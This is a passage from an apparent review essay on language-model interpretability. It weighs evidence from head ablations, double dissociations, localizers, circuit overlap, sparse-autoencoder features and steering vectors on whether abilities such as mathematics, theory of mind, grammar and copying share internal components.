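If the 24 tasks count equally, wiping out one of them can lower the average by at most 0.042. Removing common sense lowered it by 0.118, so scores on other tasks must have fallen too. Removing logical reasoning lowered it by 0.037, which a drop on logic questions alone could explain. Mathematical computation disappeared without lowering the average. These results are hard to reconcile with a single capability behind all 24 tasks, because an edit that weakened such a capability enough to ruin mathematics should have lowered the other scores too. But Fu and colleagues report only the average, so we can't check which scores fell along with common sense, or whether they fell in a fixed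 ratio.

The scores of zero are suspicious. For their main experiments, Fu and colleagues define accuracy as the share of questions on which the model gives the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. If that definition also applies here, a model that had merely lost the ability would score about 50%. To score zero, a model must give the wrong answer the higher probability every time, which requires it to tell the two apart. The training could well have caused this, because the formula it minimised keeps falling after the two probabilities are equal. In several of their examples, the edited model did favour the wrong answer. So some of these edits may have reversed the model's answers without removing the ability.

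The test sets were also small, with 20 to 40 questions each, so the slight rise in spatial reasoning amounts to one question. How much an edit damages other tasks depends on the settings. In a separate experiment, an edit limited to the ten most important components cut common-sense accuracy by 21 points but lowered the overall score only from 0.50 to 0.47.

### Ablations that improve a task

Removing part of a model sometimes improves its performance. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter reported this in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* (October 2026) for three models with about 3 billion parameters. They removed each attention head in turn, selected the ten whose removal helped a task most, and tried removing every combination of up to three of those. They then tested the best combination on questions not used in the search.

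Scores improved for all 12 pairs of model and task. The largest gain was on Arithmetic, where SmolLM3, a model from Hugging Face, rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 68.0% to 74.3% on the same test. Most other gains were one to three points, and some are too small to mean much. For example, SmolLM3 solved eight more of the 500 MBPP problems.

An ablation can't teach a model arithmetic, so this one must have elicited an ability that SmolLM3 already had. An intact model's score can therefore underestimate what it can do, and every drop in this section is measured from such a score.

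To explain how training could leave a harmful head in a model, Nguyen and colleagues built a toy model with three heads and two tasks. One piece of the input is useful for task B but should have no effect on task A. The model can't distinguish the two tasks, so training gives that piece half the weight task B needs. Each task then has the same squared error, t². Training also tends to put each piece of the input into a single head. With probability 4/9, the head that handles that piece handles nothing else. Removing that head reduces the error on task A to zero and raises the error on task B to 4t².

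In the toy model, a single ablation improved one task and harmed another. A similar result in a real language model would be strong evidence against a single capability behind both tasks. For the language models, though, Nguyen and colleagues report only the effect of each ablation on the task it was chosen for, and they don't claim that the toy model explains those gains.

### Why the size of a drop can mislead

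Setting a head's output to zero puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, so some of the damage may come from later layers receiving unfamiliar input rather than from losing what the head does. Using the head's average output instead of zero makes the input less unfamiliar. When Bair and colleagues did this with the GSM8K heads, the score fell by 36.3 points on GSM8K and 55.4 on Arithmetic. The ratio of these drops, 0.66, is almost the same as with zeros, so this problem seems minor for the mathematics heads.

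Other parts of a model can also compensate for a removed part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout (randomly switching parts off during training). *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this effect for single attention heads on a million tokens of text. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, other parts partly compensated for the removal of many later-layer heads, but seldom completely.

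Repair makes a head look less important than it is, and it can also distort the proportional-change test. If two tasks depend equally on one head, but the model has a backup that works for only one of them, removing the head will mostly harm the other task. The ratio of the drops will then reflect the backup, not the loadings. A drop in both tasks is therefore stronger evidence that they share a part than a drop in only one is that they use separate parts.

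The number of heads removed also affects the ratio. Mishra found that accuracy on GSM8K stays almost unchanged as the first heads are removed, then falls sharply. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters lost half their accuracy after about 40 of their 336 heads were removed. If accuracy on two tasks starts to fall sharply at different points, the ratio of their drops changes as more heads are removed, even if both tasks depend on the same capability. Bair and colleagues' ratios stayed steady, at 0.67 and 0.73, when they used 200 or 300 random tests to choose the GSM8K heads, although the drops were larger.

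A large drop also needs to be compared with the effect of removing other heads. Mishra switched off a single head in a 7B reasoning model and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 68.8% to 1.4%, but switching off one of three randomly chosen heads from early layers also lowered it by 45 points. Although the larger drop could suggest a reasoning head, Mishra draws no conclusion from it and recommends comparing such a head with 10 to 20 random heads from each group of layers. Bair and colleagues included a random-head control. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6 points on average and Arithmetic accuracy by 0, far less than removing the mathematics heads did.

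Huang compared removing the five most important heads for the copying task with removing 1,000 random sets of five. None of the random sets did as much damage on held-out examples, which showed that the heads mattered but not that they were specific to copying. Removing them hurt copying more than sums, but the probability of a gap at least that large by chance was 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger repeat. Comparing the two tasks without also testing random heads would not have revealed how weak the evidence for specificity was. The same experiment on a smaller version of GPT-2 did find heads specific to copying, so the result can depend on the model.

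A part can be necessary for a task without being where the task happens, just as a car needs its fuel line to run but the fuel line isn't the engine. When Bair and colleagues kept the heads their search had found for a task and switched off most of the others, the model did poorly.

### Lesions in a machine that people understand

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this kind of reasoning on a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and an early Atari games console, running the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. All three games still started after the removal of any one of 1,565 transistors, and none started after the removal of any one of another 1,560. Removing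 any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games from starting.

A game fails without a particular transistor if it needs the simple operation that transistor helps carry out, such as adding two binary digits. A researcher who did not know how processors work might instead have announced a "Donkey Kong transistor", a reading Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". The result is unlikely to hold for other games.

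Removing the 1,560 transistors stopped every game because all the games run on the same processor. These shared failures don't show that the processor has a general ability to play games. Universal heads may be similar. If tasks share a capability, we would expect them to share parts, but they would also fail together if we removed a part that every program needs in order to run at all.

The comparison has limits. Bair and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, their heads also mattered for a second benchmark of the same ability, whereas Jonas and Kording expected their transistors to fail that kind of check. Jonas and Kording also say that removing transistors could have been more informative if the processor had been doing only one thing, such as repeating the same mathematical operation. Researchers can come close to this with a language model by giving it only sums, which may be why the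 two heads that read the numbers in a sum have the clearest role.

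## Tests of whether two abilities share the same parts of a model

Neuropsychologists studied the effects of brain damage long before anyone ablated a language model. If a stroke leaves a patient unable to read but still able to do arithmetic, they call this a single dissociation. It doesn't prove that reading and arithmetic depend on different parts of the brain, because reading might need more of a resource that both use.

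Suppose a language model's scores on logic puzzles and on sums both depend on one capability, η. The puzzles need 60% of the model's normal level of η, and the sums need 30%. An ablation that halves η will ruin the model's scores on the puzzles but not on the sums, even though both depend on η.

In a double dissociation, one ablation ruins a model's performance on puzzles but not on sums, and a second ablation does the opposite. No single capability that helps with both tasks can produce this result, because each ablation would have to leave the model with less of that capability than the other did, which is impossible.

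The argument assumes that more η never makes a task harder. The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner pointed out in 1988 that if one task gets worse as a process gets stronger, a single process can produce a double dissociation. For example, a habit of writing long solutions might help with mathematics but lower scores on a test with a tight length limit. An ablation that weakened the habit would then harm mathematics, and one that strengthened it would harm the length-limited test. Dunn and Kirsner recommended looking for two tasks whose scores move together under some changes and in opposite directions under others. A single process can't produce this pattern if strengthening it always helps or always harms a given task.

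Even when a double dissociation rules out a single capability, it doesn't establish that there are separate modules. In *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), Tim Shallice accepted that double dissociations would be a good way of finding modules if the mind had them, but he warned that other kinds of system could produce double dissociations too. David Plaut gave an example in *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (1995), in which he damaged a small artificial neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Damage to one set of connections mostly impaired abstract words, and severe damage to another set mostly impaired concrete ones. The network had no component for either kind of word, but it had come to rely on some connections more heavily for one kind than for the other. Equally large lesions in the same place also had different effects, so Plaut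 warned against relying on single patients.

Two tasks can show a double dissociation and still share most of the parts they use. If sums need parts P and S, and puzzles need parts Q and S, removing P alone will impair only sums and removing Q alone will impair only puzzles, though both tasks need S.

### Two ways of copying a text

The clearest double dissociation in language models concerns copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) starts from a theory that people read by two routes, one that converts letters into sounds and one that goes straight from a word to its meaning. Patients with deep dyslexia have lost the first route, and one of them read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

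Language models process text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters. Llama-2-7b splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". Earlier research had found attention heads, called induction heads, that copy repeated text one token at a time. Feucht and colleagues looked for other heads that copy whole words. They gave a model a random sequence of tokens ending in a word such as "waxwing", then repeated the sequence and recorded each head's output just before the word was due to reappear. They inserted each output into a run on a text whose first half contained different tokens and so gave no clue to the word. If an inserted output made the model more likely to predict "ax" two tokens later, after "w", the head was probably carrying the whole word. To find heads that copy single tokens, they used random tokens and looked only one token ahead. Few heads ranked near the top on both tests.

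If copying words and copying meanings depend on different heads, removing the top heads from one ranking should harm only one kind of task. Feucht and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their averages over ordinary text and tested the models on lists of ten words. The models had to translate each list, give synonyms or antonyms for its words, or copy it exactly. Some of the lists to be copied exactly were nonsense.

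In Llama-2-7b, removing the whole-word heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying nonsense. Removing the token heads left it unable to copy nonsense, though it could still translate. When Feucht and colleagues asked it to copy sentences with the top 32 token heads removed, it often paraphrased them instead. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly. In Pythia-6.9b, which had much less training text, the effects of removing token heads were less clear.

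The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, presumably because either set of heads can do it. If Feucht and colleagues had tested only English copying, neither set would have seemed important.

Word length could have explained the result, since the whole-word heads were chosen for their effect on words of several tokens. When Feucht and colleagues controlled for length, the separation was weaker for single-token words but still present. The whole-word heads might also carry information about the task, as "function vector" heads do. In both Llama models, the same head ranked highest of both kinds. To check this, Feucht and colleagues copied head outputs between translation prompts. Copying the outputs of the whole-word heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one made the model give the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Copying the outputs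 of function-vector heads changed the output language but kept the meaning. These results suggest that the whole-word heads do carry meanings.

The separation is incomplete. For example, one of the strongest token heads in Llama-2-7b also attends to the ends of words, as the whole-word heads do. The result is still evidence against a single copying ability, because weakening one ability could not ruin the copying of nonsense but spare translation in one case, and do the reverse in another. But the result concerns very specific operations, and the researchers could closely control what each task required. Abilities such as understanding other people are harder to isolate.

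### Theory of mind and understanding what people mean

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to people. Pragmatic reasoning is working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, for example when the speaker is being ironic. The two seem related, because recognising irony requires some idea of what the speaker believes. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use the same parts for both abilities (the functional integration hypothesis) or different parts (functional specialization).

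Tsvilodub and colleagues first tested 48 models on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. Accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. Theory-of-mind accuracy predicted pragmatic accuracy better than scores on two general language benchmarks did. Like the leaderboard correlations, these results can't show whether the tasks use the same parts of a model, so they then used ablation.

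Tsvilodub and colleagues chose what to remove using localizers, sets of contrasting inputs that reveal which parts respond to one kind of task. Brain researchers use localizers to find the regions involved in theory of mind. People in a scanner read stories about someone with a false belief and stories about, for example, a photograph that is out of date. Both kinds of story describe something that no longer matches reality, but only the first requires thinking about a mind. In one version for models, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the question is where Tom will look. In the matching control, a bus company changes its times after printing a schedule, and the question is what the schedule shows.

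They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write 1,400 new stories modelled on four sets from brain research. For each of 20 models, they recorded the activity of every unit in the output of every layer, just before the model had to answer. They then used a statistical test to pick up to 1% of all units, choosing those whose activity differed most reliably between the target and control stories, and set them to zero. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of units whose activity differed least.

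Tsvilodub and colleagues made six predictions. The estimates below pool all the models and localizers and are in log-odds. For a model that answers 70% of questions correctly, a loss of 0.25 lowers accuracy by five or six percentage points.

| Prediction | Estimate | 95% interval | Held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the units lowers theory-of-mind scores | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 | Yes |
| It does so more than removing the control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 | Yes |
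| Removing the units lowers pragmatics scores | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 | Yes |
| It does so more than removing the control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 | Yes |
| Removing the units does not lower general language scores | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 | Yes |
| It lowers pragmatics scores more than language scores | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 | No |

Five of the six predictions held, which Tsvilodub and colleagues call suggestive evidence for shared parts. The failed prediction matters most for selectivity because it distinguishes damage to social reasoning from damage to language in general. The prediction about language scores held only because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes losses larger than the estimated loss on theory of mind. Two language benchmarks were too few to measure this effect precisely.

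The localized ablation differs little from the control ablation. If the estimates are comparable, as they appear to be, removing the control units lowered performance by about 0.19 on theory of mind and 0.23 on pragmatics, three quarters of the loss from removing the localized units. The ratio of the two losses is also about the same for both ablations (0.83). A proportional-change test on the two tasks would therefore give the same result for units that respond to other people's beliefs and for units that don't, so a stable ratio here is no evidence of a shared social ability.

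The results also depended on the localizer. Only ablating the units found with stories about false beliefs and with economic games did clearly more harm than the controls. The localizer about communicative intentions, in which the model judges whether a remark is literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless, has the most in common with pragmatics. But ablating the units it found did not have the predicted effect, which Tsvilodub and colleagues found puzzling.

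Theory of mind and pragmatics may share parts of the model because both rely on entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which object is where, such as which box contains the apple. When Tsvilodub and colleagues removed units found with the false-belief stories or the games, scores on an entity-tracking test fell about as much as the social scores. False-belief stories usually involve an object that someone has moved, so the units may track objects and people through a text rather than beliefs. In that case, theory of mind and pragmatics would still share parts, but the shared ability would not be specifically social.

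### When mathematics units do more harm

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) found less support for localizers in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also process images. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. The theory-of-mind localizer compared 10 false-belief stories with 10 stories about outdated photographs, and the mathematics localizer compared hard sums with easy ones. They zeroed the 1% of units that ranked highest, then compared the damage with the effect of zeroing the lowest-ranked 1% and 15 random selections of the same size.

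If the localizers work, removing the highest-ranked units should lower scores on the matching benchmarks more than the control ablations do. This did not happen reliably on any of the three theory-of-mind or three mathematics benchmarks. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, removing the lowest-ranked units lowered scores the most.

Jamaa and colleagues also removed the mathematics units and tested the models on theory of mind. Accuracy fell more on all three benchmarks than it did when they removed the theory-of-mind units. If the two abilities used separate units, removing the theory-of-mind units should have lowered accuracy more.

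Removing the units found by the mathematics localizer harmed mathematics no more than removing random units did. This counts against a realist reading of the result, in which the units serve general reasoning and so could plausibly matter for theory of mind as well. A realist might propose this because the localizer copies one that brain researchers use to find the "multiple demand" network, a set of regions that become more active whenever a task gets harder, whether it involves numbers, memory or logic. More likely, hard sums activate units that many tasks rely on for some basic purpose, or zeroing some units does more damage than zeroing others.

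Jamaa and colleagues suggested using many more stories. Tsvilodub and colleagues did so a year later and found the predicted effects, but the advantage over control units was still small. Jamaa and colleagues scored the answers that models wrote, while Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers, which can show a difference even when a damaged model no longer writes a usable answer.

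### Grammar against knowledge and reasoning

Some researchers question the localizer method itself. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) criticised two earlier claims to have found a "language network" in language models. One group had zeroed parameters that mattered in many languages without checking whether other abilities survived. The other, which included Jamaa's co-author Badr AlKhamissi, had zeroed the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of made-up words.

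Hanna and colleagues argue that setting neurons to zero is too destructive, especially when it includes the few outlier neurons in each layer whose values can be up to 20 times larger than the others. Even storing those values less precisely can ruin a model. A method that looks for large differences in activity is likely to select these outliers, so the "language network" might just be a set of neurons that a model needs to function at all.

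This criticism partly applies to the theory-of-mind studies, which also zeroed units. The statistical test that Tsvilodub and colleagues used divides each unit's difference by how much the unit varies, so a unit can't rank highly just because its values are large. But zeroing any outlier among the selected or control units would still do great damage, which could explain why the control ablations were so harmful.

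Hanna and colleagues instead compared circuits. A circuit is the smallest set of connections between a model's components that is enough to perform a task. To test whether a set is enough, they replaced the activity on every other connection with the activity from a similar input that has a different answer. For "The keys on the cabinet", where the next word should be "are", the substitute input was "The key on the cabinet". The circuit's faithfulness is

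F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the intact model's performance, m_∅ its performance on the substitute input, and m_C its performance when only the circuit processes the original input. Suppose performance is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones, and these three values are 0.8, −0.8 and 0.6. Then F is 1.4/1.6, or 0.875. Hanna and colleagues added the most important connections until F reached at least 0.85.

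They did this for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested formal skill, which is getting the form of language right, such as choosing the correct verb or pronoun. The other five tested functional skill, which is using language to think and communicate, such as naming a country's capital, keeping track of objects in boxes, or completing the end year of a war. According to a well-known but disputed theory, formal skills in the human brain share a language network that functional skills hardly use. If language models are organised in the same way, the formal circuits should overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with the functional ones.

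Hanna and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. They also measured cross-task faithfulness, meaning how well the circuit for one task performs another. The medians were:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

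Contrary to the prediction, formal circuits overlapped with each other hardly more than with functional ones. Almost all the overlaps were larger than chance, but much of the shared part consisted of MLPs, the layers that process each position in the text separately. Every circuit used all the MLPs, so the model needs them for any task. When Hanna and colleagues left them out, the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

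Cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit for one task performs another, gives more support to a division between formal and functional tasks. Formal circuits performed other formal tasks better than functional ones, and a clustering analysis grouped all the formal tasks together. The division was clearer when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components or single neurons. But a typical formal circuit recovered only about 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, which is very little if the tasks depend on a common grammatical ability.

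The two measures can disagree because overlap counts all connections equally, however much each one matters. Overlap also depends on the circuits' sizes. The circuit for verb agreement contained 0.71% of the model's connections on average, and the circuit for naming the colours of objects 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only 0.24. Hanna and colleagues also measured how much of one circuit another contained, which avoids this limit, and again found no common formal network.

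They also ruled out the possibility that functional tasks share parts with formal ones only because the model receives them as sentences. Circuits for plain sums and for repeating random tokens, which involve no grammar, overlapped with the formal circuits about as little as the other functional circuits did. The results come from models without instruction tuning, and the circuit methods could not handle models with more than about 8 billion parameters.

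### Thirteen kinds of grammatical error

Even if a model uses different circuits for different grammatical tasks, it might have a common signal that a sentence is ungrammatical. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for one in six models with up to 9 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of them grammatical, covering 13 kinds of error.

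Hardy and Padó searched for the signal with sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that translate a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each feature will have a single meaning. For each kind of error, they selected the features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences, switched them off and measured how much the probability of each sentence changed. If the features signal an error and so lower the probability the model gives a sentence, switching them off should make ungrammatical sentences more probable.

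Hardy and Padó set three criteria, and a kind of error counted as confirmed only if all three held in the same layer:

- Switching off the features makes ungrammatical sentences more probable, by more than switching off the same number of random features does.
- Grammatical sentences change very little, and no differently than with random features.
- The effect favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones, again by more than with random features.

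Testing 13 kinds of error in six models gave 78 cases. The first criterion held in 61 cases, the second in 19 and the third in 30, including results that were not statistically significant. Only one case, in GPT-2, met all three with statistical significance. No features were consistently shared by all 13 kinds of error.

Some GPT-2 results show why so few passed. The figures are changes in a sentence's log probability, in the layer that did best for each kind of error. Random features changed the log probability by less than 0.05 in every case.

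| Kind of error | Change for ungrammatical sentences | Change for grammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Question words without a proper gap later in the sentence | +0.59 | +0.20 |
| Mismatched determiner and noun ("these book") | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Mismatched subject and verb ("the keys is") | +0.26 | +0.23 |
| Question words taken from a phrase that does not allow it | −0.80 | −0.73 |

For subject–verb agreement, the features affected grammatical and ungrammatical sentences about equally, so they probably reflect how fluent or expected a sentence is. For the errors with question words and gaps, the effect was three times as large on ungrammatical sentences as on grammatical ones, so the signal looks partly specific. In the last row, switching off the features made the ungrammatical sentences less probable, the opposite of the prediction.

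The third criterion is stricter than its description suggests, because its formula compares the probabilities of the two sentences after the ablation without subtracting the difference that existed before. To pass, the ablated model must on average assign higher probability to the ungrammatical sentences than to the grammatical ones. Determiner–noun errors fail for this reason, even though the features affected the ungrammatical sentences four times as much as the grammatical ones. Some of the failures therefore come from the formula, but the most common ones, on the second criterion, do not.

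The negative result is evidence against a single error detector of the kind that sparse autoencoders can find. Hardy and Padó accept that their selection method may have missed the right features, that the autoencoders may have merged those features into others, and that the signal may be spread over several layers. Setting criteria in advance is still useful, because nearly every kind of error would have appeared to have its own detector under the first criterion alone.

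### Imitating two language disorders

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether removing different heads from a language model could produce two kinds of aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and drop small grammatical words, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but with little content. The study targeted both disorders because the contrast between them resembles a double dissociation between grammar and meaning.

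The researchers asked 11 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, to tell the story of Cinderella and to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia doing the same tasks. Damaged models often produce loops or stray symbols that no patient would, so they also trained it to recognise these "model scrambles" from 259 examples.

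To find a lesion, the researchers first removed each head alone and ranked the heads by how much the model's answer then resembled the target disorder. They removed heads in that order until the classifier gave the disorder a probability above 0.5, then restored every head that wasn't needed. They searched for lesions that produced Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and aphasia of any type. Of the 66 combinations of model, task and target, 54 succeeded and the other 12 produced scrambles. Experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the answers they checked from the damaged models.

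If the two disorders come from damage to different abilities, their lesions should share few heads, and each lesion should cause the same disorder in other answers. But in the 13 cases where the search found both lesions for the same model and task, they shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, about three times the overlap expected by chance. When removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it nearly always made the answer more Wernicke-like as well (the median rank correlation was 0.93).

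The shared heads may just be heads the model needs in order to write coherently, like the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found. The chance level is based on picking heads at random, but any search for damaged speech will favour heads whose removal damages speech. A better control would be lesions found by searching for an unrelated kind of failure, such as answering in the wrong language.

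The disorders also did not carry over to other prompts. When the researchers tested the Broca and Wernicke lesions on the other story and on five new requests, such as describing a happy childhood memory, the intended disorder appeared in only 1 of 184 cases. The lesions did damage language in general. Across all the successful lesions, the median score on 15 short questions about comprehension and repetition fell from 8.5 to 4. The probability of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about history and facts also fell.

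The disorder therefore seems specific to one answer, rather than a general effect of removing those heads. Each model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and the search tried many combinations of heads until that answer had the right style. In the median lesion, restoring any one of 83% of the heads undid the disorder, but the resulting speech was usually scrambled, not normal. From the Cinderella stories alone, a researcher might have reported a double dissociation between grammar and meaning, which the new prompts would have contradicted.

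The classifier adds some uncertainty. It was 83% accurate on unseen transcripts that occurred only once in its data, but it recognised only 38% of the Wernicke transcripts among them. Missing some Wernicke-like answers would make the transfer to new prompts look weaker than it was. But such errors can't easily explain a result as low as 1 in 184, because the classifier recognised 81% of the Broca transcripts in the same test.

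The same study calculated the average difference between the internal activity that patients' transcripts and healthy speakers' transcripts produced in the models, then steered intact models by adding that difference to their activity. The classifier found the intended disorder in 67 of 153 of the steered models' answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 when the same models were lesioned. The models have internal activity that distinguishes the two disorders, but the search for heads did not find parts that control it.

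## Steering a model's internal activity

In the aphasia study, steering produced the intended disorder on new prompts far more often than removing attention heads did. Steering also lets a researcher choose the strength and direction of the change, while ablation normally switches a part off.

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Steering replaces one of these lists, h, with

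h' = h + αv

where v is the steering direction, a list of the same length, and α (alpha) is a number that sets the strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

Most methods for finding v start from two sets of texts, one with the property of interest and one without. The simplest method subtracts the average activity on the second set from the average on the first. Suppose a layer's activity were only two numbers per token, averaging (3, 1) on texts with careful reasoning and (1, 1) on other texts. Then v is (2, 0). Steering with α = 0.5 changes an activity of (2, 4) to (3, 4), and steering with α = −0.5 changes it to (1, 4). Another method trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that tells the two sets apart, and uses the probe's weights as v.

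### Turning a capability up and down

Suppose that v corresponds to a shared capability η, and that a push of strength α raises η by kα, where k is a constant. The one-factor equation then gives

ΔX_i = λ_i kα

If the loadings are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 and k is 0.1, a push of α = 2 produces gains of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.10. Doubling α doubles all three gains, and reversing its sign turns them into losses of the same size. Steering along one direction with different values of α therefore gives many rows for the table of changes, and each row should be a multiple of the loadings. Researchers can also vary the amount of fine-tuning, but they can't easily run it backwards.

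The prediction holds only for moderate pushes, because a strong push in any direction can make a model incoherent. If scores fall whether the push is positive or negative, damage is the more likely explanation. A model that already uses its ability fully may have no room to improve. A direction that affects only the answer format could produce the same graded, reversible pattern, so steering experiments need the same format controls as fine-tuning.

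### Directions for reasoning

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) comes close to claiming that researchers have found η. It reports that, in four models and six datasets, the same internal features mediate reasoning ability across subjects and languages. But it describes these features as a switch between reasoning and recalling memorised material, so pushing a model towards reasoning might make it worse at tasks that need recall, whereas more of a shared capability should help with both.

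*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate the two kinds of question, but points out that studying a model at one moment can't show whether the direction stays the same after training. This matters when using the direction to measure what fine-tuning changed.

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, tested how far such directions generalise within mathematics. For 160 MATH500 problems, they compared three models' activity on correct solutions by GPT-5.1, a stronger model, with the models' activity on their own solutions. They used 60 more problems to choose the layer and strength, tested these settings on the remaining 280, and then applied them unchanged to two competitions, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

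In Qwen3-8B, all five steering methods raised the MATH500 score, by 1.4 to 2.9 points. None raised the AMC score, but the AIME score rose from 10% to as much as 26.7%. In Llama-3.1-8B, two methods raised the MATH500 and AMC scores but lowered the AIME score from 6.7% to 3.3%. Cai and colleagues conclude that gains on one benchmark don't reliably carry over to others. But AIME has only 30 problems, so the fall in Llama is one problem and the largest rise in Qwen is five. That is too few to show whether gains on different benchmarks have a fixed ratio. The steering direction also mixes style with correctness, because GPT-5.1's solutions differ from the models' own in both.

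*Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (2025) reports that steering improved Pythia and Mistral models on more varied tasks, including deduction problems and GSM8K. These gains are evidence of a shared ability only if the same steering direction produces all of them.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared base models with "thinking" models, which developers had trained further to reason at length before answering. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to sort the thinking models' sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result, and trained one steering direction for each kind. They then had the base model write the answer while the thinking model ran alongside it. Where the two models disagreed about the next token, the researchers steered the base model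 with the direction for the kind of sentence that the thinking model's activity indicated.

The table shows accuracy (in percent) for two thinking models that started from Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero learned by reinforcement learning, and R1-Distill learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

| Thinking model | Benchmark | Base model | Steered base model | Thinking model's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
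| Open-Reasoner-Zero | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| R1-Distill | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 |
| R1-Distill | MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |

On average, steering closed about 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for four that learned by imitation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, and so is a form of elicitation, while imitation teaches new behaviours. They acknowledge that the figure for imitation might instead be low because their method found poor directions.

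The controls are evidence against a single direction for reasoning. In the two pairs of models that Venhoff and colleagues checked, steering with a randomly chosen kind of sentence closed only 20 to 28% of the gap between the base and thinking models, compared with about 77% for the right kind. Random directions of the same size made the base model worse. So the gain depended on applying the right push at the right moment, not on raising a single quantity throughout. However, the thinking model chose those moments, so some of the steered model's ability came from the thinking model. The benchmarks also covered only mathematics.

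### Style, willingness and success

Some steering changes how a model writes, which is easy to mistake for a change in what it can do. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that adding or subtracting certain directions changes how often DeepSeek-R1-Distill models backtrack and how much uncertainty they express. The effect is reversible, as the test requires, but a model can backtrack more often without solving more problems.

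Steering can change a model's style as intended and still make the model less accurate. When Cai and colleagues used one steering method to shorten Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning, the reasoning became 23% shorter, but accuracy on MATH500 fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. Prompting the model to be brief made its reasoning 30% shorter and reduced accuracy only to 47.2%, so most of the damage from steering did not come from the shorter reasoning itself.

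They also steered models' willingness to use tools. A model had to decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline. With one steering method, Qwen3-8B made the right decision 42% of the time, up from 32%, compared with 40.5% when the prompt told it what to do. But the steered model then made a successful tool call in only 16% of the cases that needed a follow-up, compared with 24.5% with the prompt, so counting only the first decision would have made steering look better.

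In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a steering direction for one layer at a time, without changing the model's parameters. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a direction in the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the original and the fully trained model, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. It mainly made the model start its answer with the word "To". When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt instead, the original model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from steering.

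The word presumably leads into a worked solution ("To find the area, we..."), so it elicits an ability the model already has. In Llama-3.1-8B the equivalent word was "Step", and its effect was smaller. An opening word doesn't explain everything steering can do, because directions in earlier layers worked better than the last-layer direction. The direction in the second-to-last layer also favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution".

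### Reasoning in eleven languages

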